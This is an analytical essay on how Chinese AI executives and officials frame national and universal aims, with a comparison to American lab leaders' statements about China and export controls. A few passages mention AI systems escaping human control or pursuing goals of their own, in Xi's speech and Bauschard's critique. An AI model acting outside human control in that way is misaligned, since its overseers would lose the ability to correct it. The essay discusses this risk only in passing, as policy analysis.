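Tsai has addressed the contest between the United States and China more directly than Wu. In September 2025 he told the All-In Summit, an American technology conference, that "there's no such thing as winning the race. It's a long marathon". According to TelecomLive's *Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai says*, he argued that success depends on deploying AI faster rather than on building the most powerful model. He advised Americans to focus more on adoption and spend less on ever larger models.

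This makes the race sound less dangerous, but it is still a race, because one country can be ahead in deploying AI. Measuring it by adoption also favours China, given the industrial advantages that Moonshot's president described at Davos. It favours Alibaba too, because the company earns money when other companies run AI on its cloud, regardless of who built the model.

On 5 November 2025 Tsai used the same measure at the University of Hong Kong. HKU Business School's *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai Spoke on Technological Drivers of China's Economic Growth* (2025) summarises his view that the true test of AI is how widely people use it, and that society benefits more as use spreads. He made this argument in a conversation about technology and China's economic growth, whereas in America he used it as a reason to worry less about a race.

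Tsai's description of AI as a marathon, which gave his listeners a reason not to hurry, is hard to reconcile with what Wu said about superintelligence the same month. If AI will one day improve itself faster than people can improve it, whoever builds it first might gain a lead that others couldn't close through wider adoption. Much of the argument for treating AI as a race rests on that fear. Wu didn't draw this conclusion, and the five or six platforms he described leave room for several winners, but he still gave his listeners a reason to hurry.

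Tsai's case for open models has varied with the audience. At CNBC's Converge Live forum in Singapore in March 2025, he said that freely available models would spread AI applications, according to *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai on AI* on Alizila, the company's news site. At the World Governments Summit in early 2026, he said that Alibaba gives Qwen away and makes money from customers who pay to train and run their models on its infrastructure, according to Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI*.

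On 7 October 2026 Tsai told founders and investors in Turin that open source was Europe's chance to "truly be independent" and "the only way to go" for AI sovereignty. Constantin summarises the proposal as open models trained on European data and run on European infrastructure. Tsai was in effect recommending self-reliance to Europeans, with Chinese models as one obvious place to start. The advice partly conflicts with his explanation of the business, because a European company that runs Qwen on its own machines isn't renting machines from Alibaba. Alibaba may still gain if some of those users get used to Chinese models or later rent its cloud.

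In Paris that June, by contrast, he made a purely commercial case. He told the VivaTech conference that half of the world's economic output, about $50 trillion, comes from human productivity and intelligence, and that this was the potential market for AI. "And that's why we're all in on AI," he said. Ye's report of the speech in *'We're all in'* (2026) includes no reference to a national mission.

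The interviewer in Turin, James Anderson of the investment firm Lingotto, asked whether limits on China, including the American chip controls, had pushed its companies to innovate. Tsai agreed and compared Chinese companies to people from poor families, who are driven by having to keep "scraping". He estimated that the big American cloud companies would invest around $1 trillion in 2026, which China couldn't match. Tsai's comparison didn't mention who caused the poverty, so he could acknowledge the controls without criticising the American government. In July, *Science and Technology Daily* presented the same argument about scarcity as a matter of Chinese pride.

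### Lin Junyang's reasons for publishing Qwen

Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Qwen, gave a less strategic account of open weights at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says that much of it came about by chance. At the same summit, he put China's odds of producing the leading AI company at 20%.

Lin's team used a 1.8-billion-parameter model for internal experiments because it lacked the resources to test every idea on its 7-billion-parameter model. In 2023 a junior colleague suggested publishing the smaller model. Lin objected that it was almost unusable. The colleague replied that many master's and doctoral students lacked the computing power to experiment on anything larger, and that this model would let a lot of them finally graduate on time. Phone manufacturers later asked for a size between the two, and the team made one.

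Qwen's range of languages grew in a similar way. Lin had thought Chinese and English would be enough. Then some Koreans developing a model called Solar told him they hadn't used Qwen because it didn't understand Korean, which hurt his feelings. Friends in Pakistan kept asking for Urdu because they had no large model they could use. By January 2026 Qwen supported 119 languages and dialects, but not African languages, because the data was hard to collect. Lin said that anyone who wanted to help all of humanity still had a long way to go, and that without that goal "it might be better not to do it at all".

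Lin didn't say that open weights were good for China. His Chinese audience in Beijing would probably have welcomed a patriotic explanation, so his universalism is more convincing than the same language would be in a sales pitch abroad. He did say that open weights benefited Alibaba. For example, outside developers had noticed that when a Qwen image model removed a person from a photograph, the rest of the picture shifted slightly. The team hadn't thought to check for this and corrected it in a later version.

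Other Chinese laboratories have similar practical motives. White visited Qwen and its competitors in April 2026 and reports in *Eight Days in China* that they publish models by default because it helps them recruit and build credibility, and that they mainly decide which parts to publish and when. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time of Wu's 2025 speech, private and sold access to it through its cloud. Lin's account therefore fits the flagship less well than the small models that a student can run. Lin announced in early March 2026, less than two months after the summit, that he was leaving Qwen.

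### The White House memo

On 14 November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of giving technical support to Chinese military "operations" against targets in the United States. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US*, the memo also claimed that the company gave the Chinese authorities and the People's Liberation Army customer data, including IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records. The memo drew on declassified top-secret intelligence, but the *Financial Times* could not verify the claims. Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) noted that the memo didn't identify the alleged targets.

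The memo accuses Alibaba of handing over customers' records and of helping with an operation. The first would be serious for a company that stores other people's data, but it is a different kind of accusation from the second. The published details concern only the records.

Alibaba called the report "completely false" and described the anonymous leak as a malicious attempt to undermine President Trump's trade deal (Free Malaysia Today, *White House says Alibaba helping Chinese military target US, FT reports*, 2025). Zhipu had reassured its customers when the US government blacklisted it. Alibaba went further by appealing to the American president's own interests against whoever had leaked the memo. Its reply was meant for Washington and Wall Street, where its shares had fallen by about 4%.

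The research firm Trivium China (2025) wrote that Alibaba had largely avoided becoming a main target of American controls, but that the success of its AI models might change this. Several large American technology companies had used its Qwen models, and officials in Washington were increasingly worried about the spread of Chinese open models. Trivium asked whether the US government was looking for a reason to act against the companies that publish them.

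American policy towards Alibaba has since been inconsistent. In February 2026 the US Defense Department briefly posted a list of companies it considered linked to the Chinese military, with Alibaba on it. The US government also cleared Alibaba to buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

Accusations like these make nationalist language risky for a company with foreign business to lose. If Wu gave a speech about making China strong, American officials could quote it as evidence that Alibaba serves the Chinese state, and foreign customers might move their data elsewhere. Zhipu risked less when its directors spoke of becoming a standard-bearer for Chinese technology, because it had already been on the Entity List for eighteen months.

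But the memo can't explain why Wu and Tsai were already so restrained in September 2025, two months before it leaked. It also didn't stop Wu from making a stronger national claim a year later.

### "The most powerful AI chip in China"

On 22 September 2026 Wu returned to the Apsara Conference and announced T-Head's new chip, the Zhenwu V900. Chan reported in *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026) for the Associated Press that Wu called it the "most powerful AI chip in China today". Xi Jinping was due in Washington the next day for a state visit, with AI on the agenda. Chan opens by calling the V900 "China's most powerful AI chip", which is a slightly different claim, because Wu's version is true only if the V900 also beats the Nvidia chips in use in China.

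The rest of the speech was similar in scale to his 2025 speech. Wu predicted that machines would eventually do more than a thousand times as much thinking as people, according to The Paper's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026) (roughly, "Alibaba CEO Eddie Wu plans to train new models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters"). He also set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. In The Paper's account, he attributed the shortage of computing power to tight global supply chains and didn't mention export controls.

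Wu was more direct with investors on 19 November, the day the American rule against renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. He said that new export controls on computing power would affect Alibaba's products and services in 2027. The company might have to lower its long-term target for computing capacity and its total investment, according to Rao (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (roughly, "Cloud profits double, ten billion goes into Qwen, and Alibaba's third-quarter capital spending reaches 50.477 billion"). Tsai had described scarcity more favorably six weeks earlier, when he told the audience in Turin that it drives companies to innovate.

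Alibaba had been spending faster than its 2025 plan required. Its capital spending over the previous two quarters was more than 118 billion yuan, nearly a third of the 380 billion Wu had promised over three years. It had also sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI.

Wu planned to address the shortage with Alibaba's own T-Head chips. "Domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected," he said, as quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). Alibaba was already using T-Head chips to train its next Qwen model, and Wu expected them to be ready for the largest training runs by early 2027. After 2027, T-Head would probably supply the vast majority of the company's new AI chips. Wang Hanxing, a writer for the Chinese business outlet Dingjiao One, saw training on domestic chips as a turning point, because Chinese companies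 had usually trained their models on foreign chips and used domestic ones only to run them.

This is self-reliance as the Chinese government uses the term, but Wu defended it to investors in terms of cost. He said that profit margins would improve significantly by 2028, compared with when Alibaba bought most of its chips from others, and that he expected cash flow to turn positive in the second half of that year. T-Head's chips are both domestic and Alibaba's own, so using them serves both the government's goal and the company's profits.

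Wu said that Alibaba would buy more chips from other domestic producers to run its finished models. The company may have had little choice, because Nvidia had disclosed two days earlier that it was no longer shipping H200-class chips to China. A national motive would be easier to detect if Alibaba bought weaker chips from other Chinese makers when it could get better foreign ones.

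## How far the Chinese state shapes what founders say

Chinese founders may talk about the nation because it would be unsafe not to, because it brings money and favours, or because they believe what they say. One person can have all three motives, but each should affect public and private speech differently. The motive behind a founder's words is as hard to identify as the motive behind Alibaba's move to Chinese chips, which could reflect patriotism, cost or the lack of an alternative.

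If founders use nationalist language mainly out of fear, they should use it most when officials are listening, borrow official phrases, relax in private, and avoid some subjects altogether. If they mainly want rewards, they should use it with state investors and government customers, even in private, and drop it when selling abroad. If they believe what they say, they should sound much the same whether or not officials are listening. They should also have started talking this way before officials took an interest in them, and should sometimes act on their views even when this harms their own interests.

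### Two meetings in early 2025

On 20 January 2025 Liang Wenfeng attended a symposium where Premier Li Qiang asked for comments on the draft of the government's annual work report. The other guests came from business, education, science, culture, health and sport, according to Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025). ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang* (2025) took the invitation as a sign that China's top policymakers had noticed a company that had been little known even at home. The head of MiniMax, who attended a year later, was only the second representative of an AI company to do so, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*.

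Liang had made his main argument about China six months before the symposium, in the July 2024 interview, so official recognition can't have prompted it. He may have hoped for recognition, since officials also wanted Chinese companies to invent more. But someone trying to please them would hardly have said that Chinese companies had been freeriding on Western research for thirty years.

Four weeks after the premier's symposium, Xi Jinping met a larger group of entrepreneurs in Beijing. He had last held such a meeting in November 2018, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Xi's Messages From Private Enterprise Symposium* (2025). Six executives spoke, including the heads of Huawei and the robot maker Unitree. Fortune (2025) reported that Liang attended but did not speak. Jack Ma of Alibaba was also there, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster.

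Xi directly asked the entrepreneurs for patriotism. The official Chinese account twice uses the word 报国 (*baoguo*), literally "to repay the country". Sinocism's *Xi private business symposium* (2025) translates one instance as "a sense of national duty", while *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), the English report from the state news agency Xinhua, says entrepreneurs should "embrace entrepreneurship and patriotism". Xi also called for independent innovation. He promised to stop officials from imposing arbitrary fines and seizing property without good reason, but warned that companies of every kind would answer for illegal acts. Xinhua's shorter English report includes the protection of entrepreneurs' rights but omits the warning.

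Founders would almost certainly have understood that patriotism was welcome. Official favour was also worth money. Rumours of a meeting between the authorities and companies including Alibaba had helped push Alibaba's shares to their highest level since 2022, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2025). But the official account of Xi's remarks does not mention AI models or competition with the United States. Founders had a general attitude to adopt, but had to work out for themselves what it meant for their companies.

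### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi said more about AI, and sounded much less nationalist, in his speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. In *Full text*, the official English version, Xi (2026) began by tracing AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in the United States. He called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He still gave China a leading part, offering 5,000 training places to people from developing countries and welcoming a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai. He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American restrictions, but did not accuse the United States by name.

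On safety, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would be "always under human control". He later spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS said this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. But she thought it was unclear whether he meant the same danger as Western safety researchers, who worry about AI systems pursuing goals of their own. The Chinese word for "controllable", 可控 (*kekong*), is the second half of the official phrase *zizhu kekong*. Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, computer security or a preference for domestic technology. A founder who promises controllable AI could therefore mean any of these.

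The speech makes it harder to treat founders' talk of humanity as sincere and their talk of China as compulsory, because Xi has publicly approved both. Founders who call their open models a gift to the world are repeating something close to the official line. Irene Zhang, in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, finds the same official vocabulary of openness and inclusivity in documents going back to about 2022.

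Xi asked entrepreneurs in Beijing to serve the country and told an international audience that AI should serve everyone. A founder who followed both cues would talk about the nation at home and humanity abroad. Yang Zhilin and Joe Tsai have done some of this, but someone who only wanted to sell models abroad would do the same.

ChinaTalk's staff disagreed about what Xi was telling Chinese companies. Lily Ottinger thought he might have been telling developers who feared a crackdown that the government was on their side. Aqib Zakaria suspected that some companies wanted to close their models and that Xi was telling them not to. Zhang thought Xi was complimenting open source without saying that closed models were bad. If specialists can read the same speech as reassurance or as a warning, founders must also be guessing. Samm Sacks, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, watched officials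 at the conference use careful language that companies "will interpret and may benefit from aligning with", so the state can influence founders without telling anyone what to say.

### Jack Ma and the travel limits

Jack Ma's experience is the best-known reason for Chinese founders to be careful about what they say. In October 2020 he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ant Group, the payments company he had founded, was about to hold the largest stock-market listing in history, and within days of the speech the authorities halted it. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for monopolistic practices. Regulators had other reasons to worry about Ant's lending and Alibaba's market power, but the timing suggested that the speech had made things worse. Ma then largely disappeared from public view for years.

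Ma had criticised officials in public, but nobody had accused him of being unpatriotic, so other executives had more reason to keep quiet about policy than to make nationalist speeches. Ottinger describes AI developers still wondering whether the authorities will come for them as they did for Ma, even though analysts called his presence at Xi's 2025 meeting part of a "symbolic" end to the crackdown.

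The government has since gained more direct power over individuals. In 2025, Chinese authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg report, adds that the authorities were choosing whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. The authorities had also barred two co-founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving China while they investigated its sale to Meta.

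New exit rules that took effect on 15 September allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving China for breaking export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), relaying that report, notes that this was not a complete ban and that it was unclear how many families it covered.

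These measures are meant to stop technology and talent from leaving, and none of the reports describes officials granting or refusing a trip because of something a founder said. The measures could still make people more cautious, because a founder whose children need permission for a holiday abroad has a good reason not to annoy the officials who grant it.

Companies also need permission from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, to offer their models to the public in China. *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, published by China Chatbot, a newsletter that follows Chinese AI and propaganda, cites a late-night conversation for the claim that the CAC was leaving the industry fairly free for the time being. Companies seemed to be doing as much as they could before they got "a tap on the shoulder". According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Gizmodo reported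 in September 2026 that the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' requests to Anthropic's Claude.

The removal of WeChat links to Liang's leaked remarks in July 2026 looks like censorship, but it is unclear who was responsible. WeChat belongs to Tencent, which had just invested 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek. Tencent may have followed an official order, responded to a complaint from DeepSeek or acted out of its own caution. Fan and Li noted that the remarks still appeared in the Chinese press. Momentum Works, a firm outside China, was also cautious. Its *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026) printed only selected answers, despite its title, because the firm considered other parts more sensitive.

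### Chips and public claims

Chinese companies also need official approval to import Nvidia's best available chips. Early in 2026 the government gave DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent only conditional approval to buy limited numbers of the H200. Xi had praised "breakthroughs" in Chinese chips in his New Year address for 2026, Liu reported. An executive seeking approval therefore has a reason to praise domestic chips in public, even if the company wants Nvidia's.

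White, who visited several laboratories in April 2026, reports that Zhipu trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips, and calls this as much a geopolitical statement as a technical one. But White also reports that about 80% of Zhipu's computing power came from Nvidia chips, that the company still did most of its training on them, and that it used Huawei chips mainly to run finished models. Both accounts can be true if GLM-5, the company's most patriotic model, was an exception to its usual practice. Either fear or the hope of reward could explain why Zhipu made that exception.

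White, a knowledgeable visitor, also came away from friendly conversations with staff believing that DeepSeek had moved more completely to Huawei. About three weeks later, Liang told his investors that almost all the machines he was about to receive were Nvidia's. White may have been thinking of chips for running models, or the company may have ordered more Nvidia chips in the meantime.

### State money

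The state supports AI companies financially, but unevenly. White lists cheap computing power, grants and preference in government purchasing, and adds that no laboratory could live on these alone. Local governments offer office space and meetings with provincial leaders, and both they and the central government want shares in start-ups. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of reports by observers at the Shanghai conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found that companies planning to expand abroad often resist giving the state a stake, because state ownership can put off foreign customers. They also found that the laboratories earn little at home from selling text models, and that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. Patriotic language may therefore help a company raise money in China but worry its most promising customers, who are abroad. Alibaba and Moonshot,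 which have a lot of foreign business to gain or lose, use less of this language than Zhipu.

DeepSeek benefits from being a national champion whether or not Liang uses the term. Graylin and colleagues think its high valuation rests partly on that reputation and on the expectation that the state will support it. The national AI fund supplied only about 2% of the first round, according to figures in TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026), but state capital made up 27% of the second. Liang's private remarks had leaked by then, and state investors don't seem to have held them against him.

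The state also limits where companies can raise money. White reports that on 24 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, privately told Moonshot, ByteDance and others to refuse American investment unless they had explicit approval. Moonshot's next big announcement was the launch of Kimi K3 in July, and neither the launch post nor the model card mentioned China. This suggests that pressure of this kind does not automatically produce patriotic speech.

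### What visitors heard from staff

Western visitors to the laboratories in the spring of 2026 heard little nationalism from researchers. White wrote that at the engineering level there was "effectively no 'US vs. China'". The researchers had friends in American laboratories, cited American papers and read X every day, although China blocks it. They also liked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. China Chatbot describes technicians who used it to build their own models although access to it was blocked, including one who wrote his instructions in English. Others judged new models by Western tests because they considered Chinese tests unreliable.

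The visitors generally thought the researchers' attachment to open source was sincere, and the reasons they heard were mostly practical. A Moonshot researcher told China Chatbot that without open source "no-one knows who we are". Ottinger heard more idealistic reasons from researchers who had learned from open-source software and wanted to give something back. Some told her openness was "in our blood".

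Staff in policy and public relations sounded more like the government. China Chatbot asked a well-known Chinese AI policy expert whether open models were a worry. After a short pause, the expert said no, saying that open source helps poorer countries develop, which is the usual line in state media. The expert had told the same group that Chinese safety researchers were concerned that ordinary individuals could now drive progress in advanced AI. At another company, a non-technical employee said that open source was in the company's DNA. China Chatbot saw such remarks as part of an official story in which China offers humanity an open alternative to closed Western AI.

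This difference between jobs is some of the best evidence that the state influences what people say. Policy and publicity staff speak for the company, so they have more to lose from a careless answer and more practice at avoiding one. Researchers have more freedom to explain why openness is useful to them. The division isn't perfect, since Ottinger's researchers used almost the same image as China Chatbot's non-technical employee. An idealistic phrase can also spread within an industry without help from officials.

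The visits are also limited as evidence. White, Ottinger and China Chatbot's writer travelled in the same group for at least part of the trip, so their accounts aren't independent. White works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, and was likely to hear the best case for it. China Chatbot warns that its sources were trying hard to make a good impression, and that conference rooms were the wrong place for sensitive questions. One host, quoted anonymously in *The Beijing News*, called the visit "a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese AI large-scale models overseas" and hoped that companies such as Apple and Walmart would adopt them.

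The specific admissions are more convincing than the general friendliness. People trying to win over Americans would naturally play down rivalry with America, but they would be less likely to admit using a rival's product in defiance of a block, or to reveal disagreements inside their own company. For example, one Zhipu engineer told White that the commercial team was quietly resisting how much the engineers gave away.

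Graylin and colleagues heard more complaints about the United States in July, when they spoke to more senior people. The main complaints were about export controls and the Entity List, and the most common request was for Washington to remove companies from its lists. Many doubted that the American government would keep its side of an agreement. Businesses that want access to chips and customers can have these complaints without believing that China should prevail.

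The company leaders they met also denied any government pressure to stop publishing weights, while the press was reporting that Beijing was considering limits on exports of advanced models. Perhaps the leaders hadn't been told, the government was still divided, or it had a narrower restriction in mind. The leaders may also have preferred not to discuss the subject with foreigners.

### Which statements pressure can explain

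Pressure and reward explain the most official-sounding language well. Almost anyone could have said Zhipu's promise to be a "standard-bearer for China's original technology" or the "Chinese solutions" in state press coverage of Yang's speech. Praise of domestic chips is also weak evidence of conviction when the speaker needs an import licence. General praise for openness has been weak evidence too since Xi endorsed it, unless the speaker adds their own reasons. Lin Junyang did this with his story about students who needed a small model to graduate.

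State pressure probably affects what founders leave out even more than what they say. Liang blamed American bans for his lack of chips, Zhipu's management blamed rising demand, and Eddie Wu blamed global supply chains and, later, new export controls. By 2026 the Chinese government's import limits were also keeping Nvidia chips from companies that wanted them, but these leaders are not known to have criticised those limits in public. Fear explains this silence better than patriotism, because a patriot might well argue that the limits were holding China back.

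The public admissions of weakness at the January 2026 summit are much harder to explain as attempts to please officials. Someone trying to do that would have claimed that China was catching up, especially so soon after Xi's New Year address had praised its AI models for "racing ahead". Lin put China's chances at no more than 20%, even after acknowledging that he wasn't supposed to pour cold water on the occasion. Tang Jie went further than he needed to by dismissing the open-model rankings that made his own company look good.

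The admissions were still consistent with the Party's goal of self-reliance, which assumes that China still depends on others. The science ministry's own newspaper spent much of 2018 listing the country's technological weaknesses. Chinese executives can evidently say that America is ahead. Saying that Chinese policy is part of the reason is riskier, and neither Lin nor Tang said so.

Liang's private remarks are harder to classify. He was franker about Nvidia with investors than he had been in public, as one would expect if fear shaped his public statements. But he still expressed hope for Chinese chips when he thought officials and the public weren't listening, and he said DeepSeek spent money on Huawei partly to support the domestic industry. This is consistent with him believing what he says in public, although his investors also wanted to hear that he had an alternative to Nvidia. The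 2024 interview is better evidence of what he believes, because he gave it before he had official status to protect and included an unflattering history of Chinese business.

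## Comparison with what American lab leaders say about China

If American executives use nationalist framing as readily as Chinese ones, pressure from an authoritarian state can't fully explain it. A stronger claim is that swapping the countries' names would turn one side's speeches into the other's. The American statements compared here come mainly from leaders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, who have argued at length about China.

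### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the American chip controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The essay starts from the scaling laws, which he had helped to document. When engineers find a cheaper way to train models, he wrote, companies spend the savings on smarter models, so they don't need fewer chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027.

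Amodei was sure that American companies would have that many chips, but not that Chinese companies would. If Chinese companies got them, both countries would have such AI, and China might direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If they didn't, only the United States and its allies would have it, and even a temporary lead might become lasting because AI can help build better AI. Amodei said that only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China.

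He didn't regard DeepSeek itself as an adversary. He wrote that its staff seemed like "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology", but were "beholden to an authoritarian government". He added in a footnote that he wanted to prevent that government from gaining military dominance, not to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

Amodei relied on reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips, though he said he couldn't be certain of them, and concluded that export controls were not the main reason for the company's inventiveness. But Liang Wenfeng had called the chip bans DeepSeek's main problem six months earlier, and according to the leaked transcript, the company had the equivalent of only about 20,000 chips in May 2026. If the transcript is right, Amodei underestimated how much the controls were hurting DeepSeek, which would strengthen his case for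 them.

Anthropic expanded the argument in a May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, proposing that the United States and its allies "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. The company used the word "race" but warned that it can wrongly suggest a finish line. It described a continuing contest between democracies and authoritarian regimes that includes winning users at home and abroad. This is similar to Joe Tsai's marathon comparison, except that Tsai didn't say which political system should come out ahead. Anthropic also wanted a large lead for safety reasons, because it thought closely matched companies in the two countries would all feel more pressure to release models without proper precautions.

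Tarun Chhabra (2025) used stronger national language when he testified for Anthropic before a Senate committee that December. He said AI companies had a responsibility to "put America's national security first", and cited Anthropic's refusal to serve companies under majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world. He may have meant that companies should put security before profit, rather than that America should come before other countries. But Liang, Tang Jie, Yang Zhilin and Eddie Wu are not known to have said anything as direct about China.

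In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. He wanted companies in democracies to coordinate first, and democratic governments then to try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He thought this could be done without giving up the American lead. He also asked the US government to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a *Global Times* article carried by People's Daily Online, he expected such measures to widen the lead significantly over three to five years.

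On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again supported both safety talks with China and strict export controls. He still opposed a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He therefore wants to slow down, but the race argument limits how far he would go.

Amodei's estimates don't show the lead growing. In January 2025 he put DeepSeek's V3 model 7 to 10 months behind American ones. In the November 2026 essay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Anthropic blames smuggled chips, computing power rented outside China, and distillation. The US government had also approved sales of the H200 in the meantime, so the strict controls Amodei wanted have never been fully tested.

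Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would matter so little. Amodei's answer depends on AI improving itself quickly enough for a small lead to grow. But Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that powerful.

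### OpenAI's submission to the White House

In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led coalition on AI. The company made a similar case on 13 March 2025 to the White House, which was collecting proposals for a national AI plan. Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wrote that American-led AI should prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). He considered DeepSeek's R1 at best equal to several American models, but took it as a sign that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

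Lehane also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He argued that the Party could compel the company to make its models cause harm, and that Chinese law requires it to hand over users' data. These are reasons to keep DeepSeek's models out of critical infrastructure, but they don't show that the Chinese state was funding or running DeepSeek, because the state has such powers over any company in the country. High-Flyer was funding DeepSeek at the time, and the national AI fund didn't invest until 2026.

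Lehane used competition with China to support most of his requests. He counted 781 AI bills in American states and asked the federal government to protect companies from state rules, including rules on the security of the most advanced models. He argued that state rules would burden American companies while Chinese ones could avoid them. He wanted the law to let companies train on copyrighted material, since Chinese developers probably had access to the same data. He also asked for help with infrastructure, more government use of AI and coordinated bans on Huawei's chips in other countries.

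The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group, accused OpenAI of hiding protectionism in "democratic garb". OpenAI did have a commercial interest in these requests, since freedom to train on copyrighted books would have been valuable to it even if DeepSeek had never existed. It therefore had reason to issue Lehane's warnings about China whether or not the danger was great, though that doesn't make them false.

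### The four questions side by side

Each statement in this table answers one of the questions that help to place national language.

| Question | Chinese leaders | American leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Who is "we"? | Liang, July 2024: for thirty years "we basically didn't participate in real technological innovation" | Amodei, January 2025: companies in democracies must have better models "if we want to prevail" |
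| Who or what is the rival? | Liang, May 2026 (leaked): OpenAI, which would lose to companies content with a smaller share of the economy | Lehane, March 2025: "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" |
| What is to be gained? | Zhipu's directors, July 2026: a "standard-bearer for China's original technology" | Anthropic, May 2026: a lead of 12 to 24 months, so that democracies set the rules |
| Who was listening? | Wu, November 2026: investors, whom he told that new export controls would affect Alibaba's services | Chhabra, December 2025: senators, whom he told that chip access was the main thing that could let China catch up |

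Leaders on both sides think in terms of nations, although Amodei usually speaks of democracies as a group. They also present their companies' sales as good for their country. Zhipu's management hoped to help turn "Made in China" into "Intelligence in China". OpenAI accused Zhipu of wanting to lock in Chinese systems, and a year later Anthropic wrote that "locking in trusted American infrastructure" abroad would deny the Chinese side a foothold.

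Both sides also tend to stress their own weakness when they discuss the size of the gap. Lehane warned that the American lead was narrowing, and ten months later Tang told his audience in Beijing that it might still be widening. But Lehane followed his warning with a long list of requests, while Tang asked for little more than room to do research.

American executives borrow official language, much as Chinese companies repeat Party phrases. Lehane opened his submission with a line from President Trump's executive order about sustaining "America's global dominance". In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote to the same White House office that keeping the national lead depended on "chips, data, talent and energy", and asked the government to act on energy. The closest Chinese parallel, Li Guangmi's appeal at the January 2026 summit for more capital and computing power for young researchers, was much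 vaguer. Chinese executives may make detailed requests in private.

### Where the likeness ends

Chinese lab leaders mostly talk about catching up, which a company can do without holding anyone else back. Amodei and Chhabra want to preserve the American lead, partly by limiting what Chinese companies can buy. Some of this difference comes from the two sides' positions, since a company that is behind has no lead to defend. Chinese founders might ask for restrictions of their own if their models moved ahead.

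The American leaders also describe a contest between political systems, which Chinese executives rarely do. Zhang Peng of Zhipu spoke of "two different development paths or philosophies", but he was talking about how companies raise money and choose their goals. Liang and Yang don't describe the United States as a threat. Officials in Beijing would hardly have objected if they had, so fear of their own government doesn't explain their restraint. They may be worried about American sanctions and foreign customers, or they may not see the United States as a threat.

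In China, confrontational language comes mostly from officials and the state press, while in the United States company leaders use it themselves. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The foreign ministry also objected to the "fearmongering", according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026).

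One possible reason is that the two sides expect different things from AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China is content to stay one or two years behind in models and to put AI into robots, drones and other applications sooner. It says the Chinese "don't really believe in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence" and so aren't frightened by a short American lead. This fits Tsai's advice to concentrate on adoption, but not Wu's prediction of self-improving superintelligence or Liang's expectation that models will develop their own successors.

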